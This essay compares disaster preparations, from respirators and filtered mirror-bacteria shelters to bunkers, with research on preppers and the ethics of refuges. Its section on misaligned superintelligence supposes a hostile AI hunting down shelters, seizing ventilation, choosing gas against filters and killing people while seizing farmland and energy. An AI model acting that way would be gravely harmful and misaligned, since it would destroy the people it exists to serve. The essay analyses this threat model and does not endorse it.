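Pandemic diseases usually spread from person to person, so a household that can stay at home for several months will avoid most of the danger, and good masks make the remaining trips much safer. *The four pillars*, a biodefence proposal on the EA Forum, compares masks by how much they reduce the particles a wearer inhales. A disposable N95 mask cuts them by a factor of about 10 to 100. A reusable respirator of the kind Norman recommends cuts them by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more, and can last over ten years in storage. If two people meet wearing respirators that filter both incoming and outgoing air, and each respirator gives a hundredfold reduction, the combined reduction is 10,000-fold.

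All this depends on knowing that there is a pandemic. HIV usually takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms, and it spread for decades before doctors discovered it. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone knew how dangerous it was, and a bunker owner would probably carry the infection inside.

The people who design biological shelters worry most about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might not eat them. *The four pillars* describes a worst case in which they infect people, animals and plants, survive in soil and dust, and spread around the world within months. Staying away from other people would then not be enough, because the air outside could be deadly.

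A positive-pressure tent keeps the air inside at a slightly higher pressure than the air outside. A fan blows air into the tent through HEPA filters, which catch very fine particles, and the air escapes through any gaps. As long as air keeps flowing outwards, a bacterium has almost no chance of drifting in through a small hole.

The hard part is getting the incoming air clean enough. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000*, an EA Forum post by someone starting a company to make such shelters, calculates how much filtering four people would need for a year. It allows each person 40 cubic metres of fresh air a day, twice what they are likely to need. That comes to 58,400 cubic metres a year for all four, which the post rounds up to 100,000. If each cubic metre holds 10 million living microbes, as in the worst dust storms on record, about a trillion will reach the filters. To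 keep the chance of any getting through to 1 percent, the filters can let through no more than one in 100 trillion.

One HEPA filter of the kind described in the post lets through one particle in 2,000. Five in a row would in theory be more than enough, but tests at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, found that filters in series let through one particle in a trillion on average and one in 10 billion at worst. For the tent, that would mean about one microbe a year on average, or about 100 at worst. These figures assume dust-storm air all year, which few places would have. The post conservatively assumes that a single microbe could kill everyone inside, so the filters need to do at least 100 times better than the average result at Los Alamos. The author is fairly confident that they can, but the design's safety still depends on extrapolation.

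A 2025 Business Insider article by Rob Price features two people already planning to use or sell such shelters. One is an AI safety researcher whom Price calls Henry. According to a Chinese translation republished by 不懂经 (2026) in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, Henry's method is to buy a positive-pressure tent of the sort used for growing plants, stack several professional-grade HEPA filters in front of the air intake, and fill the tent with food, water and supplies. He expected this to cost less than $10,000, including three years' food.

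The other is Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm who fears that AI will help people create mirror life within five to ten years. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* reports that Horn's company, Fønix, sells a ready-made shelter for $39,000 and planned its first deliveries for 2026. Someone who follows Henry's recipe correctly might save most of that money, but a badly sealed filter would ruin the protection, and they might be unable to tell.

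According to the EA Forum post, the materials for a six-person shelter cost $46,400, or $7,733 per person, including power, food and equipment for going outside, but not labour. The post also lists conditions that would be hard to meet in a crisis. The tent has to stand inside a garage, barn or other building, because strong gusts can push dirty air in against the fan. Water should come from an old, deep aquifer. The best protective suits the author found let in about one particle in 50,000, which makes every trip outdoors dangerous. The shelter protects people only while its fan is running. The author hopes that governments will protect the workers who keep the grid running, and suggests solar panels, batteries and a propane generator in case the power fails.

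Three years of food may not be enough, because mirror bacteria might never go away. In the post, the shelters are a way to keep more people alive while others find a way to live outside again. *The four pillars* describes staying inside as "not a viable long-term strategy". The proposal estimates that between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to prevent essential services from collapsing. A private shelter is much more likely to save its owner if those workers have respirators.

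The tent's thin plastic does almost nothing against gamma rays. To protect against fallout as well, its owner would have to put it up in a basement or another heavily built space. A concrete bunker without enough filters blocks gamma rays but can let in contaminated air.

### Misaligned superintelligence

A wealthy founder could prepare for every hazard discussed so far by combining thick walls, years of food and the best available filters. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, argues that such a shelter would not save anyone from a superintelligent AI that had turned against humanity.

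Unlike fallout, a superintelligence could change its behaviour when someone goes underground. In A. Nobody's view, it would probably find the shelter through any record of its location and then choose an attack to suit the defences. It might take control of the ventilation, collapse the entrance or wait for the food to run out. A HEPA filter stops particles but not gases, so an attacker that knew about the filters could use a gas. The owner can plan for each of these attacks and still lose to one that no one has thought of.

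The owner would also have nowhere to go afterwards, because in A. Nobody's account the AI has reshaped the world for its own purposes or dismantled the systems that keep people alive. Even a well-equipped bunker eventually needs spare parts and people who know how to fit them.

Waiting in a shelter wouldn't help against a hostile superintelligence either, because it would still be there decades later and might have become more capable. Fallout, by contrast, loses 99 percent of its radioactivity within 49 hours.

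The weakest step is A. Nobody's claim that the AI would hunt down every last person. A. Nobody argues that even one survivor poses some risk to the AI, and that a rational system would remove any risk above zero. But rational agents often accept tiny risks when removing them would take a lot of resources, as searching the whole planet would. A. Nobody also put the question to ChatGPT, which answered that no one could survive. That answer isn't extra evidence, because the prompt told ChatGPT to assume that the AI did not intend to leave survivors.

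A. Nobody briefly makes a stronger argument, that the AI might kill the survivors without looking for them. If an AI that was merely indifferent to people took over farmland, fresh water and energy for its own projects, people in remote places could die as a side effect.

One reply is that the attacker might not be a superintelligence. The disaster might instead fall in Norman's "messy middle", for example if terrorists used AI to design a virus or governments went to war over control of AI. Ordinary preparations for blackouts, fallout and pandemics would then be useful again, because a virus can't use property records to find a bunker and a war between governments can end. The best-known bunker proposal from inside an AI company also concerned a danger on this scale. According to Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) in Fortune, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to protect researchers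 from governments that might try to seize the technology. The reply doesn't show that a bunker would work against a superintelligence, so a buyer who relies on this argument should count only the probability of the lesser disasters.

Another reply is that even a superintelligent attacker would not necessarily kill everyone. Developing a weapon that reaches every person on Earth might take experiments, materials and time, so the AI might prefer a quicker method that killed most people and left the rest too weak to interfere. There could then be scattered survivors, but bunker owners are unlikely to be well represented among them. A few people living without electricity in a distant forest are easier to overlook than a compound with a generator, a supply road and planning records, though they would be safe only until the AI had some use for the forest.

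The danger from a hostile AI might also be temporary. If an AI released a deadly virus and people elsewhere then managed to shut the AI down, a filtered shelter could keep its owner alive in the meantime. This is probably the strongest argument for a bunker against a hostile AI, but it works only if the AI is powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe and weak enough for the survivors to defeat.

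The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the attack leaves any survivors, one in ten that the bunker is among the places spared, and one in ten that its owner can go on living afterwards. The bunker then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the owner's chance of surviving such an attack. Even if the owner thinks the attack is 30 percent likely, a $39,000 shelter would have to add 1.3 points to break even at $10 per micromort. The three guesses could easily be wrong, but the shelter would be a sensible purchase for this purpose only if they were much too pessimistic.

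### The hazards compared

The cheap kit here includes a reusable respirator, and the bunker has thick walls, filtered air and about a year's supplies.

| Hazard | How long protection must last | Usefulness of a cheap kit | Usefulness of a bunker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long blackout or cyberattack | Days to weeks, possibly months | High for the first weeks | Little more than a well-equipped house |
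| Nuclear fallout | A day after one explosion; up to a month or more after a large attack | High with a basement or large building nearby | High in heavy fallout, if the owner is close by |
| Nuclear winter | Years | Very low | Low without several years' food |
| Pandemic that spreads between people | Months, perhaps longer | High if the household can stay at home | Slightly higher; low if the disease spreads unnoticed |
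| Mirror bacteria | Years, perhaps indefinitely | Low | Possibly high while supplies last, but unproven |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Indefinitely | Almost none | Almost none |

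## What surveys and fieldwork show about people who prepare

Most people who prepare for disasters own something much closer to the cheap kit than to the bunker. The popular image of a prepper is a man with a rifle who is sure that civilisation is about to end, and some academics have shared it. *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns* (Mills, 2018) quotes the film scholar Gwendolyn Foster, who described the subjects of the television series *Doomsday Preppers* as largely "eagerly awaiting the coming of the apocalypse". But television producers choose people who will entertain viewers, so the series is a poor guide to other people who prepare.

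### How many people prepare

In FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024), 48 percent of 7,604 American adults said they had assembled or updated emergency supplies in the past year, and 37 percent said they had made a plan. Fifty-one percent thought they were prepared for a disaster.

The measured share of Americans who prepare depends heavily on the question asked. FEMA's figure for people who had gathered supplies fell from 81 percent in 2020 to 33 percent in 2022. It is unlikely that half the country got rid of its supplies, because the later question covered only the past year. A family that filled a cupboard in 2019 and left it alone would not count. The rise from 33 to 48 percent the following year is also hard to interpret, because FEMA used both telephone and web interviews for its *2022 National Household Survey* (2023) but only web interviews in 2023.

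Far fewer people count as prepared under a stricter definition. A survey by the American public health agency (CDC, 2021) found that fewer than 3 percent of respondents had all the plans that FEMA recommends, and 44 percent had none.

The Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, a summary of FEMA's survey for the following year, notes that few people could last more than two weeks without water or power. The number who could last a month must therefore also be small.

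Mills uses "prepping" for something more demanding than getting ready for a storm, and cites estimates that three to five million Americans do it, which would be between 1 and 2 percent of adults. The estimates are weak because they come from a financial news article and a wedding magazine's website. Preppers are also hard to count because many hide what they own.

So preppers might be half of American adults or one in a hundred, depending on the definition. The larger group does not look especially unreasonable. FEMA asked people about particular hazards, choosing about 500 people in high-risk areas for each one except pandemics, which it asked everyone about:

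| Hazard | Think it likely to affect them | Have experienced it | Assembled or updated supplies for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 96% | 83% | 53% |
| Pandemic | 82% | 77% | 36% |
| Earthquake | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Coastal flood | 60% | 27% | 26% |
| Radiological emergency | 48% | 14% | 16% |
| River flood | 43% | 26% | 20% |

People mostly store supplies for the hazards they expect and have lived through. Grist's *Floods, fires, and false confidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a separate study of nearly 3,000 American adults, in which those who had been through a natural disaster were more likely to have supplies and an evacuation plan.

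FEMA worries more about people who underestimate their risk, such as the 57 percent of people in areas prone to river flooding who think a flood is unlikely to affect them. They may be right, since even the house in Campbell's flood example will probably stay dry for 30 years. But a kit can be worth buying even when a flood is unlikely, and only a fifth of people in those areas had assembled or updated one to prepare for a flood.

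Whether people prepare also seems to depend on what they can afford, not just on their judgement. Among people whom FEMA classes as socioeconomically disadvantaged, 41 percent had assembled or updated supplies, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. The gap almost disappears for precautions that cost little or nothing. For example, 37 percent of the disadvantaged group and 38 percent of the others had made a plan.

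### Thirty-nine American preppers

Household surveys provide little information about the people who prepare the most. To find out what they expect, Mills recruited 39 preppers in 18 American states through appeals on popular prepping websites. Between March and November 2014, he recorded interviews with them and looked at their homes and supplies. He typically spent three or four days with a family, joining activities such as medical training and butchering livestock.

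Hardly any of this fitted the stereotype of preppers. They generally expected even the worst disaster they could imagine to be temporary. One, whom Mills calls Ray, thought that most things would be repaired "to a reasonable extent within a few months". They were also unsure that any disaster would come. Ten compared their supplies to an insurance policy, and a woman called Monica said she hoped never to need hers.

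They feared events such as terrorist attacks, foreign wars, epidemics, natural disasters, economic collapse and damage to the power grid. They did not think any one of these was particularly likely, but they thought the combined risk was too large to ignore. The expected-value formula rests on the same reasoning.

Because Mills visited preppers in their homes, he could compare what they told him with what they had stored. Most had enough for no more than a few months, which fits their expectation of a temporary crisis. Floyd, in rural Georgia, had food for 90 to 180 days. People kept their supplies in garages, spare bedrooms and under the stairs. Only one married couple had a bunker, and nobody else wanted one. The sample is therefore a poor guide to bunker owners, and neither Mills nor the other researchers discussed here studied billionaires.

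Many of the preppers' worries came from the news. Hurricane Katrina was the event they most often gave as a reason for starting. During the interviews, 32 of the 39 brought up Ebola and the terrorist group ISIS, the two biggest disaster stories of the period, without being asked. Official advice also influenced some of them. Joshua became more interested after he heard that FEMA recommended keeping two weeks of water, and Zack decided that if the government was telling people to prepare, it might be worth thinking about.

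Mills shows that preppers share many mainstream fears, but those fears can be exaggerated. Two-thirds of Americans worried about Ebola in October 2014, and the outbreak infected only four people in the United States. Overestimating a threat wastes little for someone who keeps general supplies, though, because food bought for fear of Ebola is just as useful after a hurricane.

The sample probably leaves out some of the people who best fit the stereotype, because someone stockpiling for a race war is unlikely to answer a British sociologist's appeal and host him for three days. Mills treats any generalisation from 39 people as tentative. He also leaves open why these people prepare when millions of others who watch the same news do not.

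### Distrust and belief in the end of the world

Psychologists' questionnaires have produced less flattering results. In *On Post-Apocalyptic and Doomsday Prepping Beliefs* (2019), Adam Fetterman and colleagues developed a scale to measure how strongly people believe in preparing for the collapse of society. They ran seven studies with 1,034 participants, including two that compared preppers with other people. High scorers tended to be more cynical and paranoid, and more inclined to believe in conspiracies. They were also less agreeable and more comfortable with some groups dominating others. People tended to believe more strongly in the need to prepare when they had more bad experiences in their daily lives.

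Part of the disagreement with Mills may come from what the scale measures. One item is about whether people should stockpile guns and ammunition for the collapse of society. People who agree with that unsurprisingly expect others to behave badly, but someone who keeps tinned food and a radio in case of a blackout could easily disagree and score low. The results therefore probably describe survivalism better than prepping in general.

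A link between preparing and distrust doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Before Hurricane Katrina, a New Orleans resident who distrusted the federal government might have stored extra water for that reason, and would have been right to expect federal help to come late. The correlation also doesn't show which causes the other. Cynicism may lead people to prepare, reading about disasters may make people who prepare cynical, or a bad experience may make people cynical and lead them to prepare.

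People who believe an apocalypse is coming seem more likely to prepare for disasters. *Preparedness Behavior and the Apocalypse* (2023), which used an American survey from early 2021, reports a strong positive association between apocalyptic beliefs and measures of disaster preparedness. This is compatible with Mills's finding that most preppers do not expect an apocalypse. Suppose that 30 percent of people expect one, and that 60 percent of them prepare, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Believers would then make up only 39 percent of the people who prepare.

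In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse…* (2026), Billet, White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans after six smaller pilot studies and found that nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. Few Americans could manage for more than two weeks without water or power, so most of those who expect the end have probably not stored much for it.

That may be more consistent than it looks. The researchers measured how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans or divine forces will cause it, how much control they feel they have, and whether they think it will be good or bad. Someone who expects God to end the world and a paradise to follow has little reason to store water.

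The differences also affect what people want society to do. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, the university's account of the research, reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw global risks as greater and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support preventive measures. The study measured attitudes to global risks, not whether people stored supplies at home, and it did not test whether their beliefs about when the world would end were correct.

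### British mothers before Brexit

Reasonable preparation can still lead people to make plans that would alarm their neighbours. *‘Othering’ the unprepared* (2023), by Kerrane, Kerrane, Bettany and colleagues, draws on interviews from January to April 2019 with 21 British mothers who were stockpiling food in case leaving the European Union caused shortages. The researchers found the women through online groups with about 16,000 members. All were white and middle class, including teachers, an accountant and a solicitor. All but one had enough food for three to eight months, and the other, Sarah, had two boxes under the stairs because that was all she could afford.

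None of these Brexit preppers had formally practised prepping before, according to Kerrane and colleagues' earlier paper, *(Invisible) Displays of Survivalist Intensive Motherhood among UK Brexit Preppers* (2021). They also had reasonable grounds for concern. In January 2019 major supermarkets wrote to the government to warn of significant disruption to food supplies if Britain left without a trade deal. Ministers had played down the danger and told people not to stockpile, but about one in five Britons reportedly did.

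The women seem to have had better reason to expect disruption than hunger. Operation Yellowhammer, a government planning document published that September, assumed that the worst delays at the Channel ports might last up to three months. It predicted less choice and higher prices, but no overall food shortage. Three months of groceries was a cautious response to that forecast, and the family could eat them later whatever happened. Eight months was harder to justify, though one participant's daughter had coeliac disease and might have struggled to find safe food even in a mild shortage.

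Many of the mothers looked down on parents who had not prepared, calling them lazy or feckless, and ignored how much money and space their own supplies took. Hannah, who had known poverty, and Maria, who had a chronic illness, were more sympathetic. But the women generally agreed they would not share food outside their immediate families. They were harshest about people who had voted to leave the EU. One said those voters "can all starve", and another said that if either her children or theirs had to go hungry, she knew whom she would choose.

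A few planned to profit. Paula, whose family drinks tea, bought good coffee to trade on the black market and pointed out that she was not hoarding insulin. Anna, a parish councillor, said she would use her bow and arrow to protect her family from looters. The researchers describe her as the most extreme of the group. In *The dark side of preparing for disaster*, Kerrane and colleagues warn that encouraging households to become self-sufficient could foster an "everyone for themselves" mentality.

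These interviews are good evidence of how the women justified their plans, because they could explain themselves at length to someone outside their circle. They are much weaker evidence of what the women would have done, since it is easier to refuse food to an imaginary Leave voter than to a hungry child next door. The women were also speaking during a bitter political argument, and their plans were never tested by the shortages they feared, because Britain eventually left with a deal. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not tell whether preparing had made the women less generous. Parents who had not stockpiled food might also say that they would feed their own children first.

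### What people do when disaster comes

Researchers who study real disasters have mostly found that people cooperate. In *Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (2006), Havidán Rodríguez, Joseph Trainor and Enrico Quarantelli examined how people behaved after Hurricane Katrina, which had led many of Mills's preppers to start preparing. News reports at the time described widespread looting and violence. The researchers found some crime, but far more improvised help. In one working-class neighbourhood, a group of friends took boats and spent about two weeks searching for survivors, living partly on foraged food and water, which an armed householder might have mistaken for looting.

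Other emergencies fit the same pattern. John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London bombings and found many more descriptions of strangers helping one another than of selfish behaviour. In March 2020, about a year after the interviews with the Brexit preppers, the coronavirus pandemic left British supermarkets short of pasta and toilet paper. Some people bought more than they needed, but within days about 750,000 people volunteered to help the health service support those isolating at home.

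Most Americans expect this kind of help. In FEMA's 2024 survey, 72 percent said they would expect aid from family and friends after a disaster, and 53 percent from government, according to American Rifleman's *FEMA Notes Decline In Disaster Preparedness*. *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* (Change Research, 2026) reports that 65 percent of registered voters were confident in their local community's ability to respond to a natural disaster, and 34 percent in the federal government's. These polls measure trust rather than behaviour, and only 12 percent of the adults in FEMA's 2023 survey had planned with their neighbours in the past year.

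Cooperation can fail, even in a short emergency. During the New York blackout of July 1977, looters damaged more than 1,600 shops and police arrested over 3,000 people. The city stayed largely calm during the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, so losing power does not by itself turn people against each other. The 1977 blackout came during a heatwave and a severe economic crisis, which may help explain the difference.

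Most of the disasters in this research were local or brief, and the survivors could expect outside help. It is harder for people to keep helping each other through a long food shortage. In a 1980 review of famine studies, the anthropologist Robert Dirks described how people at first share more than usual, then help only close relatives as the hunger continues. In the last stage, even families may stop sharing. Someone preparing for a nuclear winter therefore has more reason to worry about hungry neighbours than someone preparing for a hurricane.

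The Brexit preppers faced, at worst, some months of patchy deliveries in a country with a working government. That is much closer to the beginning of Dirks's sequence than to the end, and many of the women might have been more generous than they expected.

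## How prepping differs from reducing the risk to humanity

A mother who stored three months of groceries before Brexit made a possible shortage easier for her own children to bear, but no less likely. An official who found a quicker way to get lorries through Dover would have reduced the chance of a shortage, which would also have helped families who had stored nothing.

Economists have had names for these two approaches since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance from self-protection. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler does in a burning house. Self-protection, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains, changes only the probability of a loss, not its size. New wiring, for example, makes a fire less likely.

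Ordinary insurance is little use against the end of the world. As Cook and Graham point out, Ehrlich and Becker's theory covers goods that a market can replace, and a life is not one of them. The insurer might also no longer exist to pay the claim.

### Who benefits

Groups, like individuals, can insure and protect themselves. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies both ideas to countries. A national grain reserve, for example, is a form of self-insurance, and it feeds households that have stored nothing. Comparing prepping with risk reduction therefore means asking who benefits from the spending as well as what it does.

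| | Mainly the owner benefits | Everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster becomes less likely | New wiring, for a house fire; almost nothing, for a global catastrophe | Fixing a warning system that could report a false missile attack |
| The disaster does less harm | Stored water; a private shelter | A vaccine stockpile; a refuge |

The top left of the table explains much of the difference. A homeowner can make a fire less likely in one house, but nobody can make a nuclear war less likely only for themselves. Someone who moves to New Zealand reduces the harm a war would do to them, but the war remains just as likely. Anyone who makes the war less likely helps billions of people who contributed nothing. Each of them has a selfish reason to leave the work to others, so people acting alone will tend to do too little of it.

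*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's defences into three layers. Suppose terrorists want to release an engineered virus. Prevention stops them from starting an outbreak. Response keeps the outbreak from becoming a global catastrophe, for instance through early detection and isolation. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, because some people live far from the infection or have years of stored food. Prevention belongs at the top right of the table, and response and resilience at the bottom right.

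A private shelter most resembles resilience, since both keep people alive after other defences fail. But its owner builds it for himself and a few companions, and any benefit to humanity is a side effect. A refuge is a shelter or isolated settlement meant to let humanity continue, whoever is inside.

The researchers express the risk of extinction as a product:

Extinction risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it becomes global × chance that it then kills everyone

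If those chances are 10, 20 and 5 percent, the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent. Halving any one of them halves that risk, so someone who cares only about extinction should begin with whichever is cheapest to halve. A chance close to 100 percent is usually hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid that causes a catastrophe at all will almost certainly cause a global one, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend money on deflecting it or on securing food supplies. If the budget is large enough, they recommend spending on all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each soon run out.

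The layers differ much more in how many people they save now. Suppose a global catastrophe would kill either half of the world's 8 billion people or all of them. With the chances above, the expected number of deaths is 84 million. Halving the chance of the initial catastrophe prevents 42 million expected deaths. Halving the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone prevents only 2 million, although it reduces the risk of extinction by the same amount.

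### When 99 percent die

Whether those two improvements are equally good depends on a question that the philosopher Derek Parfit raised in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between the first and second outcomes, but he believed the difference between the second and third was very much greater.

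Counting only people alive today supports the common view. With a population of 8 billion, the 99 percent war kills 7.92 billion people, and the war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. Parfit's view depends on also counting people who have not been born. If the last 80 million people would otherwise rebuild, and humanity would last another million years with 100 million births a year, then killing them also prevents 100 trillion later lives. That is more than 10,000 times the number of people who die in the 99 percent war.

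A person with average luck has a 1 percent chance of surviving a war that kills 99 percent of humanity. Moving from peace to that war lowers their chance of survival by 99 percentage points, and moving from that war to extinction lowers it by only one more. A family that wants to survive therefore has almost no reason to pay for a refuge on the other side of the world, though a longtermist, who wants to prevent extinction, can have a strong one.

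A working bunker does much more for its owner than for humanity. In a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people, it may save his life, but adding one survivor to 80 million makes almost no difference to humanity.

Parfit's comparison is weaker if the survivors do not recover. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, objects that treating extinction as a separate category neglects catastrophes that leave survivors but do permanent damage. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, took a similar view on its blog. It considered extinction much less likely than other global catastrophes, except perhaps in the case of advanced AI, and saw some chance that civilisation would never fully recover from one of those others. If a collapse with survivors were 20 times as likely as extinction, and recovery failed one time in ten, the permanent loss of humanity's future would be twice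 as likely to come from collapse as from extinction. Someone who accepts Parfit's view would then have good reason to help prevent disasters well short of extinction, which also threaten most people alive today.

Grilo (2024) raises a different challenge in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, arguing that avoiding extinction does not automatically lead to a vast and flourishing future. It might only lead to a slightly better world, such as one where the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt replied that averting a death usually adds a good deal to someone's life expectancy, unless it only delays the death by a few moments.

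Both could be right about different refuges. A hundred people sealed underground with three years of food will only delay extinction if they come out to poisoned soil, but they might have descendants for thousands of years if they can farm the land. A refuge has enormous value under Parfit's argument only in the second case, so its designers have to plan for what happens after people leave it.

### Whether a shelter weakens the reason to prevent disaster

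Some people worry, with reason, that wealthy founders with bunkers will care less about preventing the disasters they have prepared for. Suppose a shelter raises a founder's chance of surviving a catastrophe from 10 percent to 60 percent. His chance of dying in it falls from 90 percent to 40 percent, so if he cares only about his own survival, the shelter cuts his stake in prevention by more than half.

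For most people this hardly matters, because they can do so little to change the risk. If a campaigner lowers the chance of nuclear war by one in a billion and values her own survival at $10 million, her personal benefit is worth about 0.9 cents. Having a shelter reduces that to 0.4 cents. Both amounts are too small to motivate her, so she must be campaigning for other reasons, which the shelter doesn't affect.

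A founder who runs a company with dangerous technology may have much more influence. Suppose he would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, which values his survival at $1 billion, and is deciding whether to release a product that adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. The extra danger costs him $9 million without a shelter and $4 million with one. If he is purely selfish and expects to earn $6 million from the release, he would go ahead only if he had the shelter.

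Insurance companies face a similar problem, which they can partly solve by charging less to customers who take precautions. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance priced this way can even lead people to protect themselves more. Bunker prices give founders no such incentive, because builders don't charge less to those who make the world safer.

A bunker reduces its owner's stake in preventing a disaster only to the extent that it would protect him. By the earlier guesses, it would add at most 0.1 percentage points to his chance of surviving an attack by a misaligned superintelligence. If he would certainly die without it, his stake in preventing the attack falls from the full value of his life to no less than 99.9% of it. An AI executive who understands this has almost as much selfish reason to prevent such an attack as an employee without a bunker. But if he wrongly believes that his bunker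 will save him, he may become careless without being any safer.

The effect also shrinks if life after the disaster would be worse. If the founder thinks it would be worth half as much as his present life, his stake falls from 0.95 to 0.7. A shelter can't preserve the ordinary world of hospitals, restaurants and friends, which is most of what he wants to protect.

The shelter has even less effect on the founder's reasons for prevention if he cares about other people. Suppose he has four close friends with no place in the shelter, and he values each of their lives half as much as his own. If each has a 10 percent chance of survival, they add 1.8 to his stake in prevention. The shelter then lowers that stake from 2.7 to 2.2, a drop of 19 percent, compared with 56 percent if he were purely selfish. If he also gives each of the world's 8 billion people one-millionth of the weight he gives himself,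 and they face the same odds as his friends, their lives add another 7,200, and the shelter lowers his stake by less than a hundredth of one percent.

So the arithmetic is most worrying when the owner is powerful, selfish and likely to survive in the shelter, though we cannot tell from it how many founders fit that description. For a generous owner, the shelter's price may matter more than its effect on the owner's incentives, because money spent on the shelter cannot also fund research into preventing the disaster. A $300 kit diverts little money from such research.

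### Five thousand homesteads

Even a selfish prepper might help humanity without meaning to. A 2016 blog post argues that people who buy remote farmland, store food and learn to live without modern supplies may be providing a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. They could keep the species going if a catastrophe killed everyone else. Preparing for extinction may be a poor investment for each prepper, who will probably never need the farm and might die anyway. But humanity loses little if 0.0001 percent of its members, about 8,000 people today, assume the worst.

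The blogger estimated that the idea would cost about $750 million. A prepper's homestead in the United States cost between $130,000 and $350,000, but land is cheaper in most other countries, so $150,000 seemed a fair average for farms scattered across the world. The blogger guessed that humanity would need about 5,000 of them for a good chance of returning to its present condition.

The blogger judges preppers by the effects of what they do, and people with ugly politics can still grow food. Another strength of the argument is its focus on farms, which can feed people indefinitely, whereas the blogger doubted that bunkers could be a long-term solution. Still, the blogger expects homesteads to prevent extinction in only some disasters, rating them highly against pandemics and moderate climate change, and perhaps against nuclear war, but giving them no value against a hostile superintelligence.

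The blogger admits that the money could do more elsewhere. The $150,000 for one homestead could supply a whole town in a poor country with malaria nets and treatment for parasitic worms, saving hundreds of lives or improving thousands. Charity evaluators have used a figure of about $4,500 for each life saved by malaria nets. At that rate, the $750 million for the whole scheme would save roughly 167,000 people. The homesteads would house 20,000, assuming four people lived on each. Even if all of them would otherwise have died, the nets would save about eight times as many people. The case for homesteads therefore depends almost entirely on the benefit to future generations.

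It also depends on nobody else being able to do the same job. The blogger concedes that uncontacted tribes already give the species about as much insurance as anyone can expect, although they would not preserve modern science or liberal values. The world also has hundreds of millions of small farms, many of them run with little fuel or machinery, so adding 5,000 more would barely change the number of people who know how to grow food. It might help somewhat if the newcomers chose unusually isolated places and kept good libraries.

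Real preppers rarely prepare in the way the argument requires. Mills found that most kept a few months of supplies at home, which would help them through a hurricane and leave more for other people to buy, but would not sustain civilisation through a lost decade. The scheme requires people to farm continuously in scattered places and pass the work on to their children. The $750 million covers only buying the farms, not keeping people on them for generations.

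### Refuges built on purpose

If scattered preppers are an unreliable way to save the species, the alternative is to build refuges for that purpose, as the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2008. Hanson argued that a disaster might leave humanity close to the minimum number of survivors it needs to continue, so a small protected group could prevent extinction. He thought as few as 100 people living permanently in a refuge would significantly improve the odds. Jason Matheny had noted in 2007 that fewer than 100 founders originally populated the Americas and Polynesia.

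Hanson suggested filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they use, whereas a luxury bunker is built for the comfort of wealthy owners who probably lack those skills. A hundred people cannot run an industrial society, and their machines would soon break down. They might have to start again with hunting and gathering, then move to simple farming when there were enough of them.

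In 2015 the philosopher Karim Jebari proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. He borrowed the idea of a safety barrier from engineers, who often separate parts of a system so that one failure cannot destroy everything, even if they have not foreseen its cause. Constant occupation gives these refuges a big advantage over private bunkers, which usually stand empty until their owners see danger coming. People who already live in a refuge don't need a warning or a flight to get there.

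Refuges are difficult to engineer. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), by Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, considers refuges that can function without anything from the Earth's surface, which would protect people from both the disaster and dangerous survivors outside. The occupants would need to produce food without sunlight, which the researchers think chemical synthesis could make much easier. An underground refuge also has to get rid of the heat from its people and equipment, and the researchers suggest using networks of pipes or choosing a site in ice or near running groundwater. Refuges in space would cost far more, though space missions with other purposes could cover part of the cost. The paper concludes that refuges "show much promise".

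A whole island could serve as a refuge instead of a bunker. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island nations by how well they could preserve a population through an extreme pandemic, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest. These countries already have farms, hospitals, power stations and millions of people with different skills. They need no air filters if they can keep infected people out. But an effective quarantine could also stop a founder who owns land there from reaching it.

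COVID-19 partly tested whether places can serve as refuges during a pandemic. GCRI's *Pandemic Refuges* describes how China and Western Australia, which were very different but both highly motivated to stop the virus, did well for much of the first two years. China then struggled to contain the Omicron variant, and Western Australia decided to open its borders. Islands could still serve as refuges from a deadlier disease, since people would probably tolerate much stricter controls if it killed half of those it infected. But the border has to stay closed until there is a vaccine or some other way to live with the disease, and one mistake is enough to let in a sufficiently contagious virus.

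The philosopher Nick Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges add much. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), he argues that a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. He thinks most proposed disasters fail at least one of the last two conditions.

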